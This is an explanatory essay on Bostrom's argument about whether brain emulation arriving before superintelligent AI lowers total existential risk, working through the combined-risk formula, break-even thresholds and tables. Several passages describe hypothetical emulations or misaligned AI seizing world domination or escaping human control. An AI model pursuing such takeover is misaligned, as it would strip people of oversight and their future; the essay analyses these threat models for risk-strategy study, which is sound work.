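# Brain emulation before superintelligent AI: the combined risk of two transitions

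## Why emulation first could mean two dangerous transitions

A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that copies a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years about whether the world would be safer if emulations arrived before superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The argument for that order is that an emulation would at least be a copy of a human mind, while a machine mind built from scratch could have almost any goals. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that emulations would probably not be the last machine minds to arrive. A world that got through the arrival of emulations would then probably have to get through the arrival of superintelligent AI as well, and either transition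 could end in disaster.

### What an emulation is

In the usual proposal, technicians would preserve a brain and scan it in fine detail, software would turn the images into a model of the neurons and their connections, and a large enough computer would run the model. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap for the idea, distinguishes emulation from simulation. Suppose a system has an internal state x(t) and an output g(x(t)), and its state changes under an input I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second program simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the system only if its internal rule of change is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no copy could track its original moment by moment. Sandberg and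 Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

A chatbot trained on someone's letters might answer most questions as she would, but it would be at best a simulation of her, and the resemblance might not hold in situations the letters didn't cover. An emulation is supposed to copy whatever in her brain produced the letters. This matters for safety because the hope of getting human motives along with human abilities depends on it.

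In Sandberg and Bostrom's account, builders of a brain emulation would need a complete inventory of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They would not need a theory of how thought works, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language she cannot read. Emulation therefore requires less theoretical insight than AI does, but more from microscopes, image processing and computing power.

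The quality of an emulation matters a great deal, because the safety argument is mostly about faithful copies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three grades: a faithful emulation has the knowledge, skills and values of the original; a distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work but has partly non-human dispositions; and a generic one is something like an infant that has lost the adult's memories and skills but can learn. He expects the first emulations to fall short of the faithful grade. Current technical standards also don't guarantee a faithful copy. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines a minimal brain emulation as one that covers nearly all the neurons, has an accurate wiring diagram, includes a variety of cell types and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire, so a program could qualify without being able to form new memories.

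De novo AI is AI that people design or train rather than copy from a brain. Today's AI models are of this kind, even though their artificial neural networks descend from early mathematical models of neurons. Neuromorphic AI is an intermediate case that borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any person's mind or motives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes it as a partial brain emulation but classifies it as AI of novel design, which seems right for questions of risk. Bostrom suggests counting a system as an emulation if it reproduces the values, or the full range of thinking and evaluating tendencies, of some individual or of a generic human being. A machine with an excellent copy of the visual cortex but no human concerns would therefore count as AI. He also expects neuromorphic designs to be less safe on average than other AI, because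 engineers could combine mechanisms copied from the brain without understanding how the whole system would behave.

### Why copied humans looked safer

Bostrom lists three supposed advantages of emulation over AI, and he has doubts about each of them.

One is that people know a great deal about what humans can and cannot do, whereas in 2014 nobody had any experience of human-level AI. But knowing what a person can do when she is scanned is different from knowing what she will become once engineers start enhancing her, and Bostrom thought careful programmers might build an AI that was easier to predict under modification. The contrast has also weakened since then. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers can see far more of the internal states of language models than of human brains, and will have put much more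 effort into testing the models.

Another is motive, which matters most. An emulation would be more likely than an arbitrary AI to care about what people care about. Bostrom accepts this but questions how much safety it provides. Capturing someone's values may require a more exact copy than capturing her ability to do useful work. Humans can be selfish and cruel, and even a person chosen for exceptional virtue might behave unpredictably as software, with superhuman intelligence and a chance at world domination. Some biological evidence supports the worry about exactness. The same LessWrong post notes that antidepressants alter emotional processing and that a single small genetic variant measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change might then resemble the original person on a long course of some drug. Its temperament and learning would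 be different, but it would still be recognisable and far from a mind with no human concerns.

The last is the pace of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. Emulations might bring a slower one because they would use computing power inefficiently, leaving less spare hardware for a sudden expansion, and because they might surpass biological humans only in speed and numbers, not in quality of thought. Bostrom finds this unclear, and *Superintelligence* also gives a reason to expect the opposite. If accurate neuron models are the last missing piece, with scans and fast computers already available, a program that had produced only the electronic equivalent of a seizure could become a working mind more or less overnight. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group commentary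 on the chapter, also treats possible abrupt progress as a reason to think the emulation transition might be the faster one. In Bostrom's view, a slower takeoff also has a drawback, because it makes it more likely that several rival powers will share the outcome.

None of these doubts defeats the case for emulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), restating Bostrom's list, points out that emulations need only be safer than the other routes to human-level machine intelligence to be an improvement. Someone very worried about AI could accept all of Bostrom's points about human failings and still prefer a digitised human. But even if emulations were much safer than AI, the order in which the two arrive would raise a further problem.

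### One wave or two

Bostrom argues that mature AI would make emulation obsolete for every purpose except preserving individual human minds. Emulation, however, would leave AI as feasible as before, and AI would still be the more powerful technology in the end.

If de novo superintelligence comes first and goes well, emulations may follow. Respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, thought AI could help emulations arrive sooner, and the LessWrong post estimates that they would probably arrive at least a year or so after human-level AI. But the world would already contain a superintelligence more powerful than the emulations, so their arrival would not create a second dangerous transition.

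Suppose emulations come first and that goes well too. The world then has human-level machine minds, perhaps very many of them, but no superintelligent AI. People can still build it, and so can the emulations. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* observes that since human brains can design AIs, emulated ones presumably can too, and that they could speed themselves up by adding hardware. The first transition would thus supply a workforce to bring about the second. Bostrom uses the researcher Carl Shulman's term "technology coupling" for this sort of link, in which developing one technology has a robust tendency to lead to another.

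A diagram in the chapter sets the two histories side by side, with one risky transition in the AI-first row and two in the emulation-first row. Bostrom asks us to compare the danger of AI developed without emulations with the danger of emulations plus whatever danger AI still poses afterwards, rather than with the danger of emulations alone. The later AI danger counts only in worlds that survive the emulation transition. Under the diagram, he notes that the AI transition might well be safer in a world that already had emulations. Emulation first is preferable only if this reduction in AI risk outweighs the risk of the extra transition.

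Bostrom writes that there "may be two waves", and he is right to be tentative. A singleton, a single decision-making power able to prevent any rival from challenging it, could emerge from the emulation era and forbid superintelligent AI for as long as it held together. Or emulations might enhance themselves gradually, replacing the faculties they inherited from humans with purpose-built ones until they became superintelligent. The second transition would then still happen, but within the emulations themselves and without a clear date. It would be ruled out entirely only if emulation turned out to be as good as machine intelligence gets, and Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that.

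Copies of one AI program could pass skills and information to each other quickly and directly, whereas human minds have to use language, which is slow. An emulated surgeon could be copied a thousand times, but she would still have to teach an emulated lawyer her skill. A mind designed from the start could also leave out the machinery that evolved for dealing with a natural environment, which is of little use inside a computer. It could exploit the speed at which computers carry out one step after another, which biological brains cannot do. Engineers could also add modules to it for tasks such as planning, data mining or running simulations. Bostrom adds that companies could patent AI more easily than emulations, and that using it might raise fewer moral problems than putting copies of people to work.

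AI companies can already give a new ability to every running copy of a model at once by training it into the model. The LessWrong post estimates that one early emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, run at no more than about five times human speed, and cost around $40,000 an hour. The 20,000 chips in its middle estimate could instead run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model. These are rough calculations, made with an AI model's help and based on current hardware. If emulation did come first, there would presumably have been decades to build better chips, so the dollar figures probably wouldn't apply. The reasoning for AI's efficiency advantage is more reliable. Evolution built the brain under tight physical constraints and gave much of it jobs unrelated to abstract thought, and a faithful copy would inherit all of that. Better chips would therefore make emulations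 cheaper without removing AI's advantage.

### What counts as surviving

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts the possibilities into four classes. Humanity may die out early, stagnate permanently without coming near the technology it could have had, reach that technology in a badly and irreparably flawed way, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects later. A transition that ends in none of these counts as survived, even if it includes a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, as long as humanity fully recovers.

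In this definition, "humanity" means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever it is made of. A future run entirely by emulations could therefore count as a success, or as a catastrophe even if nobody died violently. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed outcome is a rich civilisation in which machines have replaced biological minds but have no conscious experience. Two people could agree on everything that would happen after the invention of emulation and still estimate the risk very differently, because one of them doubts that a program can feel anything.

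Which transition is to blame for a catastrophe also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. On Bostrom's definition, the existential catastrophe happened when the regime took hold, not when the volcano erupted. By the same logic, if a permanent tyranny arose among emulations and a badly built AI later destroyed it, the catastrophe would be a failure of the first transition.

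Their second case is harder to classify because the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether this counts as an existential catastrophe, since the loss may not be permanent but is far worse than a normal setback. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Their definition handles this case well, but it allows one civilisation to suffer two existential catastrophes in a row. Bostrom's definition is easier to use for comparing the two orders, because a permanent loss can happen only once, so a world that fails at the first transition cannot fail again at the second. However, it leaves some vagueness about near-permanent disasters. "Risk" here also means a degree of belief, roughly the confidence a reasonable observer should have on present evidence, because there are no past emulation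 transitions from which to calculate a frequency.

As of December 2026, de novo AI is far ahead of brain emulation. People use AI every day, while the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a roundworm with 302 neurons, and it cannot learn. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, estimates that human emulation is a few decades away. The question of which should come first is therefore mostly hypothetical. It would become practical again only if something, such as a long worldwide halt to AI development, gave emulation time to catch up.

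## How the risks of two transitions combine

Bostrom's comparison needs three estimates. Let q be the probability of existential catastrophe if superintelligent AI arrives without emulation before it. If emulation comes first, let p1 be the probability that its arrival ends in existential catastrophe, and p2 the probability that the later arrival of AI does, given that the world survived emulation. Emulation first is safer if the total risk over its two steps, T, is smaller than q.

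In the main text of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the total as a "sum" of two risks, the second of which applies only if the world survives the first. A reader could easily take that as an instruction to add p1 to p2. An endnote gives the exact formula:

T = p1 + (1 − p1)p2

His reason is that a civilisation can fail terminally only once. Suppose each transition carries a 20% risk, and 1,000 worlds develop emulation first. Emulation ruins 200 of them. The other 800 go on to build superintelligent AI, which ruins 20% of those, or 160. In total, 360 of the 1,000 worlds are ruined, or 36%. Adding the two risks gives 40% because this applies the second risk to all 1,000 worlds, including the 200 already ruined. The sum is always too high by the product of the two risks, p1 × p2, which here is four percentage points.

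The word "sum" is still defensible. No world can fail at both transitions, so the total risk is the 20% chance of failing at the first plus the 16% chance of reaching the second and failing there. For people who reach the second transition, the risk from AI is 20%, the same as the risk from emulation was. AI accounts for less of the total only because fewer worlds get that far.

Adding the two risks is nearly accurate when both are small. Two risks of 1% combine to 1.99%, close to their sum of 2%. But two risks of 60% combine to 84%, while their sum is 120%, which is impossible for a probability. Addition is therefore least accurate for people who think AI is very dangerous, and they are also the people to whom emulation first appeals most.

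### The chance of getting through both

It is often easier to work with survival. The chance of getting through both transitions is

(1 − p1)(1 − p2)

and T is whatever remains when this is subtracted from 1. With two risks of 20%, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which again leaves a total risk of 36%.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who put existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six in *The Precipice* (2020), used the same reasoning about natural disasters in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humanity has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. Ord argued that natural extinction risk could not be as high as 1% per century, because humanity would have been very unlikely to survive that long. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion.

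The estimated chance of survival also falls quickly with each added step when we have no idea how dangerous the steps are. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers N independent threats and treats every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each one. The average chance of surviving is then 50% for one threat, 25% for two, and (1/2)^N for all N. Complete ignorance about both technologies would therefore favour the order with fewer dangerous steps, unless there were some reason to think that the first step made the second one safer. However, a flat spread of probabilities is only one way to represent ignorance, and few people who have thought about these technologies would say they know nothing about either.

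People seem to reason poorly about this kind of problem. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce it. In the first experiment, the 783 people who completed the task and passed an attention check spread the money too evenly on average, giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem to emphasise survival did not remove this pattern.

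Elga and colleagues point out that if humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, even though the second increase is much larger. The first change makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, and the second makes it 3.2%. Better odds of surviving one catastrophe only help if humanity also survives the other, so a given increase in percentage points helps most when applied to the more dangerous one.

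In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that extinction risks are too small for this to matter, and that with risks of 10% or less one can just add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed, noting that Ord makes a similar point about very small risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, the difference grows to about 24%. Many estimates of the risk from superintelligent AI are well above 10%, so adding up the reductions is less reliable here. With p1 at 10% and p2 at 40%, cutting p2 by one point lowers the total risk by 0.9 points, while cutting p1 by one point lowers it by only 0.6.

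Elga and his co-authors recommend showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its overall risk, instead of separate measures to compare one by one. Their experiments were about dividing a budget, not about the order in which technologies arrive, but the advice seems sound for emulation too. Someone who compares emulation with AI one step at a time may notice that emulation is the safer technology and fail to compare T with q, which is the comparison that matters.

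### Whose risk the second number describes

The formula works only if p2 is estimated for worlds that have survived the emulation transition. These worlds differ from the present one in at least two ways. They contain emulations, which may have made AI easier or harder to handle. Their inhabitants have also coped with a dangerous technology, which is some evidence that their institutions are competent or that they are lucky in some lasting way.

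A forecaster could easily give the wrong number for p2. Suppose she thinks that emulation has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and that, if it doesn't, AI has a 20% chance of causing one. Asked how likely the emulation-first path is to end in an AI catastrophe, she should answer 16%, because there is only an 80% chance of getting through emulation safely. If someone then enters her 16% into the formula as p2, the result is 32.8% instead of 36%, because the chance of an emulation disaster has been allowed for twice.

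Using q for p2 is a more serious mistake, because it assumes that today's best estimate of AI risk would still apply after emulation. T would then be p1 + (1 − p1)q, which is larger than q whenever p1 is above zero and q is below 100%, so emulation first would automatically come out riskier. The substitution assumes that emulations would be no help with AI, which is one of the main points in dispute.

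The conditional definition also covers worlds in which the second transition never happens. If there is a 25% chance that the survivors never build superintelligent AI, and a 20% risk if they do, then p2 is 15%.

Bostrom's formula also holds whether or not the two risks are independent, because p2 already reflects whatever surviving the first step reveals about the second. *Universal Doomsday* and the budget experiments multiply survival chances fixed separately for each threat, which is valid only if the threats are independent. This difference matters because the risks probably are related. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks. He advises starting with the assumption that they are independent, then checking how the answer changes if they are fully correlated or fully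 anti-correlated.

### How much safer the second transition has to be

Emulation first is safer when its chance of survival is higher than that of AI first:

(1 − p1)(1 − p2) > 1 − q

Dividing both sides by 1 − p1 and rearranging gives

p2 < (q − p1) / (1 − p1)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk for the second step. If the AI transition in a world with emulations is riskier than this, it is better for AI to come first.

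If q = 50% and p1 = 10%, then out of 1,000 worlds, the AI-first path loses 500. The emulation-first path loses 100 in its first step, so it can lose another 400 and still match the AI-first path. Those 400 would come from the 900 remaining worlds, so the limit on the second transition's risk is 400/900, or 44.4%. Subtracting 10% from 50% would give a limit of 40%, which is a little too strict because only 900 worlds face the second transition.

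It is also useful to ask by what fraction emulation must reduce the danger of AI. Call the proportional reduction r, so that r = 1 − p2/q. If AI would be 50% risky without emulations and 25% risky with them, r is one half. Putting the break-even value of p2 into this definition and simplifying gives the reduction needed to break even:

required r = p1(1 − q) / [q(1 − p1)] = [p1/(1 − p1)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)]

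The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4. The required reduction is therefore the odds of catastrophe from emulation divided by the odds of catastrophe from AI first. This is our own rearrangement of Bostrom's formula, not a published result.

Counting worlds explains why odds appear. Suppose the two dangers are unrelated, and keep q at 50% and p1 at 10%. Emulation ruins 100 worlds in 1,000, but AI would have ruined half of those anyway, so the net loss is 50 worlds. AI would also have ruined 450 of the 900 survivors, and emulation must save 50 of these, or 11.1%, to offset the loss. If q is 20% instead, 80 of the 100 worlds that emulation ruins would otherwise have been fine. AI would have ruined 180 of the 900 survivors, so emulation must save 80 of 180, or 44.4%. Lowering q raises the required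 share for two reasons: emulation ruins more worlds that would otherwise have done well, and there are fewer worlds for it to save.

The table applies the formulas to five pairs of estimates, which are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column gives the total risk if emulation halves the danger of AI.

| AI-first risk (q) | First-step risk (p1) | Break-even second-step risk (p2) | Required reduction (r) | Total (T) if emulation halves AI risk |
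|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 47.4% | 9.75% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 14.5% |
| 5% | 10% | none | no reduction suffices | 12.25% |

(The 11.1% and 44.4% that swap places in the top two rows are a coincidence of the numbers chosen.)

The first two rows have the same emulation risk and differ only in how dangerous AI would be without emulation. If that AI risk is 50%, emulation has to make AI only slightly safer to break even, and halving the AI risk lowers the total risk by 17.5 points. If it is 20%, emulation has to remove nearly half of the AI risk to break even, and halving it lowers the total by only one point. Two people who agreed completely about emulations, including how much they would help with AI, could therefore disagree about which order is better because one of them is more worried about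 AI.

When both risks are small, the required reduction is close to p1 divided by q. In the third row, this approximation gives 50% instead of 47.4%, which is good enough for estimates this rough. In the first row, it gives 20% instead of 11.1%, so a pessimist about AI who used it would require almost twice the reduction needed.

In a passage quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord guesses that about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight each other in that time. The first row requires emulation to reduce AI risk by roughly the same proportion, though the comparison is loose because Ord's guess covers all existential risks, not only AI. The second and third rows require a reduction more than four times as large. That isn't impossible, since emulated researchers might work directly on making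 AI safe, but a general hope that emulations would be helpful is not enough to establish it.

In the fourth row, emulation is as dangerous as AI. Even if it made the later AI transition perfectly safe, the total risk would be 10% on either path. In the fifth row, the break-even formula gives a negative probability, about −5.6%, which means that no value of p2 would be low enough for emulation first to match the other path. The total can never be lower than the risk of the first step, so if p1 is above q, emulation first has the higher total risk, however much good the emulations would do later.

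The total can't be lower than p2 either. Emulation first can therefore lower the total risk only if emulation is less dangerous than AI first (p1 < q) and leaves AI less dangerous than it would otherwise have been (p2 < q). These conditions are easy to confuse. Bostrom judges that the AI transition would probably be safer if emulation came before it, which is a claim about p2. The reading-group commentary *Superintelligence 27* summarises him as thinking that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, which sounds more like a claim about p1. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Even meeting both conditions may not be enough. If q is 20%, p1 is 10% and p2 is 15%, the total risk of emulation first is 23.5%, which is higher than q.

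### When some catastrophes are worse than others

The formula for T treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad. Ord's book uses a similar measure. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes where that assumption may fail. A "hellish" catastrophe, which creates astronomical suffering as well as destroying humanity's potential, would be significantly worse than an ordinary one.

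This exception could matter a lot for emulation. If emulations are conscious, a permanent tyranny that could copy them at will might contain far more suffering than extinction would. Suppose that q is 20%, p1 is 10% and p2 is 5%. The total risk on the emulation-first path is 14.5%, which is below the 20% risk of AI first. But if a catastrophe in the emulation transition would be twice as bad as one caused by AI, p1 should count as 20 points instead of 10. The weighted total is then 24.5, and AI first looks better. The adjustment could instead favor emulation first if misaligned AI were the more likely source of suffering on that scale.

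The entry also includes Ord's point that some risks are more likely in worlds with high potential. Its example is AI, which might destroy humanity's future but might also greatly improve it. A measure that counts only catastrophes leaves out this possible benefit, as well as any difference between the futures the two orders lead to when they go well. Someone who thought a civilisation that began with emulations would be much better than one that began with AI could reasonably accept a somewhat higher T for the chance of that better future.

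### A smaller danger as practice for a larger one

Emulation is one case of a more general problem. Earlier in the same chapter, Bostrom asks whether superintelligence should come before or after other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. A well-built superintelligence could greatly reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risks from superintelligence. So humanity would face both sets of risks if nanotechnology came first, but only those from superintelligence if superintelligence did. Bostrom notes that this could be a reason to hurry superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology of all, as long as waiting would not make it safer.

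The argument assumes that r is zero, meaning that the first technology does nothing to make AI safer. If so, any risk it carries only adds to the total, and it should not come first.

Bostrom questions that assumption in note 5 to the chapter. He suggests that it might be better for humanity to confront a less difficult challenge first, because doing so could force it to build better institutions, coordinate internationally and think more maturely about global strategy. People might also respond more readily to a threat that was less metaphysically confusing than machine superintelligence. Facing the lesser challenge would then prepare humanity for the greater one. He says that such arguments need assessing case by case, and keeps his preference for superintelligence before nanotechnology as a preliminary judgement.

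Suppose AI would carry a 20% risk without any preparation, and facing a lesser challenge first carries a 5% risk. These are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 19. Dividing the second by the first gives 4/19, so facing the lesser challenge first must reduce the risk from AI by about 21% to keep the total risk from rising. The reduction must come from the experience or from some other effect of the first technology, because merely surviving an easier test does not make the harder one safer. The first challenge must also be less dangerous than AI. If it were equally dangerous, it would have to remove all of the AI risk just to break even.

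A first technology can also make the second transition more dangerous. Bostrom lists better computer hardware and more feasible neuromorphic AI among the consequences of nanotechnology that one would have to consider. He argues elsewhere in the chapter that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable, and he is wary of neuromorphic AI for the reasons given earlier. If effects like these outweighed the gains in wisdom and coordination, r would be negative, and AI would be more dangerous after the first transition than before it.

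Bostrom's examples of a lesser challenge are nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Emulation is a weaker example, because it raises questions about consciousness, personal identity and the rights of copies that are at least as confusing as anything in nanotechnology, and a society that had just been through it might be more divided than before. But the problems of emulation are much closer to those of AI. A government that had learned to monitor large computing centres, or to stop rival laboratories from racing to run the first digital workers, could use many of the same methods when superintelligent AI became possible. Experience with synthetic biology would probably be less directly useful.

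## Bostrom's verdict: unclear unless humanity would probably fail with AI

Bostrom gives no values for p1, p2 or q. He thinks the AI transition would probably be safer in a world that already had emulations, so in his view r is above zero. But when he adds the danger of the emulation transition, he finds it "very unclear" which path has the lower total risk. He concludes that developing emulation first should seem attractive only to someone who is "quite pessimistic" about biological humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI, even after allowing for how much people and institutions might improve before then.

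Bostrom's position is strong partly because he can concede that emulations may be no more dangerous than AI and may help make it safer. An extra transition adds some risk, but we can only guess how much safer emulations would make AI. The main reason to expect the extra risk to be small is that emulations supposedly have advantages over AI, and Bostrom doubts all of those advantages.

### The doubts about emulation's advantages

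Bostrom thought that carefully engineered AI might be easier to predict than a modified emulation. But developers now train their models and study them afterwards, so today's alternative to emulation doesn't quite fit that description.

But emulations would change after the scan. An emulation that could read a library in an afternoon would gain little if it forgot most of it, and Bostrom suggests that emulations may need architectural changes to learn without limit. He also imagines programmers adding neurons to different areas of the cortex to see how performance changes, but nobody knows how a person with twice the usual number of neurons in her frontal lobes would behave.

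An emulation would at least be unlikely to care only about making paperclips or finding digits of pi. Bostrom thinks whether that is reassuring depends on one's view of human nature. It may also depend on very few people, because owners could copy one scan many times and train each copy for a different job. He thinks a few brains, possibly just one, might therefore be enough to capture most of the economic gains. In an endnote, he asks how much would be lost if the desires of one random human, instead of those of all humanity, shaped the future. He answers only that it might depend heavily on the standard of evaluation and on whether the desires are idealised or raw.

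Engineers could try to improve an emulation's character with the digital equivalent of drugs. Bostrom notes that MDMA may temporarily increase empathy and oxytocin may increase trust, but that the effects seem to vary a good deal with context. Such variable effects would be a weak basis for trusting a mind with more power than any human has had.

Bostrom also suggests that takeoff might be slower from emulation because an AI could more easily absorb all the available computing power into one giant intellect. Yet an earlier chapter of *Superintelligence* describes how progress could speed up after the first emulation. Making that emulation might take hundreds of scanning machines, but improving it would be mostly a software problem. Programmers could look for simpler neuron models, and managers could reorganise work around staff whom they could copy, reset and run at different speeds. The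 easy gains would eventually run out, and emulations or their human supporters might win limits on copying and experimentation. But competition could also lead employers to abandon any restraint they started with.

Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 27* in 2015, doubts that emulation would bring the slower transition. In her post *Discontinuous paths*, she writes that technology nearly always improves fairly smoothly, but that with emulation people would in effect be stealing a finished design from the brain. She compares this to trying to steal an advanced civilisation's locked-up nanotechnology. Better lock-picking tools would yield no nanotechnology until one of them opened the lock, and then there would be a huge leap. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about emulations, seems to agree. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*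 quotes an exchange in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a sharp threshold in how well emulations would run as the technology improved, and Hanson replies, "Exactly."

These arguments cover the arrival of the first working emulation but not the progress from there to superintelligence, so they don't settle how long people would have to react. An abrupt arrival could also still be foreseen. Bostrom points out that a successful insect emulation would allow a decent guess at the remaining difficulty, and a mouse emulation a precise one, whereas an unexpected idea could always make AI arrive sooner. In *Discontinuous paths*, Grace also questions her own premise. She finds it strange that people often expect sudden jumps on both routes to superintelligence for entirely different reasons, and wonders whether she is overstating how smooth progress usually is.

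### How pessimistic is "quite pessimistic"?

The break-even condition can turn Bostrom's phrase into a number. With p2 written as q(1 − r), emulation first has the lower total risk when

q > p1 / (p1 + r − p1·r)

Suppose that emulation has a 10% chance of causing ruin (p1) and that developing it first cuts the risk from AI by 30% (r). The two orders are then equally risky if the risk from AI without emulation (q) is about 27%. At that threshold, developing AI first ruins 270 worlds in 1,000. Developing emulation first ruins 100 worlds in the emulation transition. AI, with its risk cut to 18.9%, then ruins about 170 of the remaining 900, which brings the total to 270 again.

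The table gives the threshold for other pairs of estimates. Developing emulation first has the lower total risk if q is above that threshold.

| First-step risk (p1) | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 53% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 71% | 45% | 33% | 22% |

If "quite pessimistic" means thinking that humanity would more likely than not fail, it describes the threshold well when p1 and r are both 10%, but not in the rest of that row. Someone who expects emulations to remove 30% of the danger should prefer emulation first even if she gives AI a 70% chance of going well. If she expects them to remove 90%, a q of just over 11% is enough to prefer emulation first, and many people with that estimate would call themselves optimists.

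A 27% chance of losing the whole future is gloomy by ordinary standards, and Bostrom may have meant no more than that. He may also have assumed a low r. Emulations could help by narrowing the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers, but he calls this consideration "not too weighty". He also imagines emulations using a six-month head start to do an enormous amount of safety research, though, which could make r large if it worked. A high p1 would also explain the wording. If emulation had a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe, it would have to halve the danger of AI to bring the threshold down to 50%.

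Another explanation is that he wanted a clear margin. When every input is a guess, a path that lowers the risk by a fraction of a point is hardly "attractive". With p1 at 10% and r at 30%, q has to reach about 54% before developing emulation first lowers the total risk by ten points. His phrase would then be about right for a middling r. But if r is 90%, a q of 22% gives the same margin, so the phrase is too strong as a general rule.

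The allowance for improvement can also change the answer, because q has to describe AI at the time it would arrive. Bostrom gives several reasons why superintelligence might be safer if it were created a few decades later. Researchers would have had longer to work out how to control a superintelligence, which he calls the control problem. Optimists could also hope for less war, better international coordination and better education. Suppose someone puts the risk at 40% for superintelligence built today and 25% for superintelligence built in thirty years. If p1 is 10%, r is 30% and AI is thirty years away, she should use the 25% and prefer AI first. AI is now advancing so quickly that there is much less time for such improvement, so the allowance should be small unless something causes a long pause.

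It is hard to tell from the book how pessimistic Bostrom was. He thought that an extremely good or extremely bad outcome was somewhat more likely than anything in between, and that it would be "overly pessimistic" to be confident of doom. An endnote uses a 20% risk of extinction from superintelligence, but only as an arbitrary illustration.

### When promoting emulation would make sense

Someone could prefer that emulation came first and still think it a mistake to spend money on trying to bring that about. Bostrom thinks that promoting emulation is most attractive to a person who meets four conditions:

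- She is very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem for AI.
- She is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, about several rival powers sharing the outcome, or about the second transition.
- She thinks emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time if nobody intervened.
- She wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The required pessimism about AI has risen from "quite" to "very". That makes sense because a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, so it takes more pessimism to justify promoting emulation than to favor emulation itself.

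The condition about early and late arrival follows from how much work emulation needs. In 2014, Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so speeding it up would matter mainly if machine intelligence of any kind came fairly late. Speeding it up might suit someone who wanted superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but feared that funding AI would bring it before anyone could control it. Bostrom thought the timescales were too uncertain for this argument to carry much weight. The condition about similar arrival times plainly fails today because AI is so far ahead of emulation.

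The first two conditions, that biological humans would probably fail with AI and that AI arriving after emulation isn't too worrying, fit together only if emulations would be far better than biological humans at handling AI. Someone who puts q at 50% and p2 at 5%, for example, is assuming an r of 90%. With that r and p1 at 10%, she should prefer emulation first at any q above 11%, so she doesn't need to be very pessimistic about humans. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who is describing where the case is strongest, not the minimum that would justify it. But it shows that the case depends heavily on r as well as on pessimism about humans.

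All of these judgements take what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which gives possible future people the same weight as those alive now. A person-affecting perspective considers only people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. It favours speed, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. When he allows for AI becoming safer over time, the best delay is still usually less than ten years. This reasoning counts against holding AI back for decades until emulation is ready. However, the paper leaves the impersonal perspective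 for future work, so it does not replace his 2014 verdict.

### Brittle arguments

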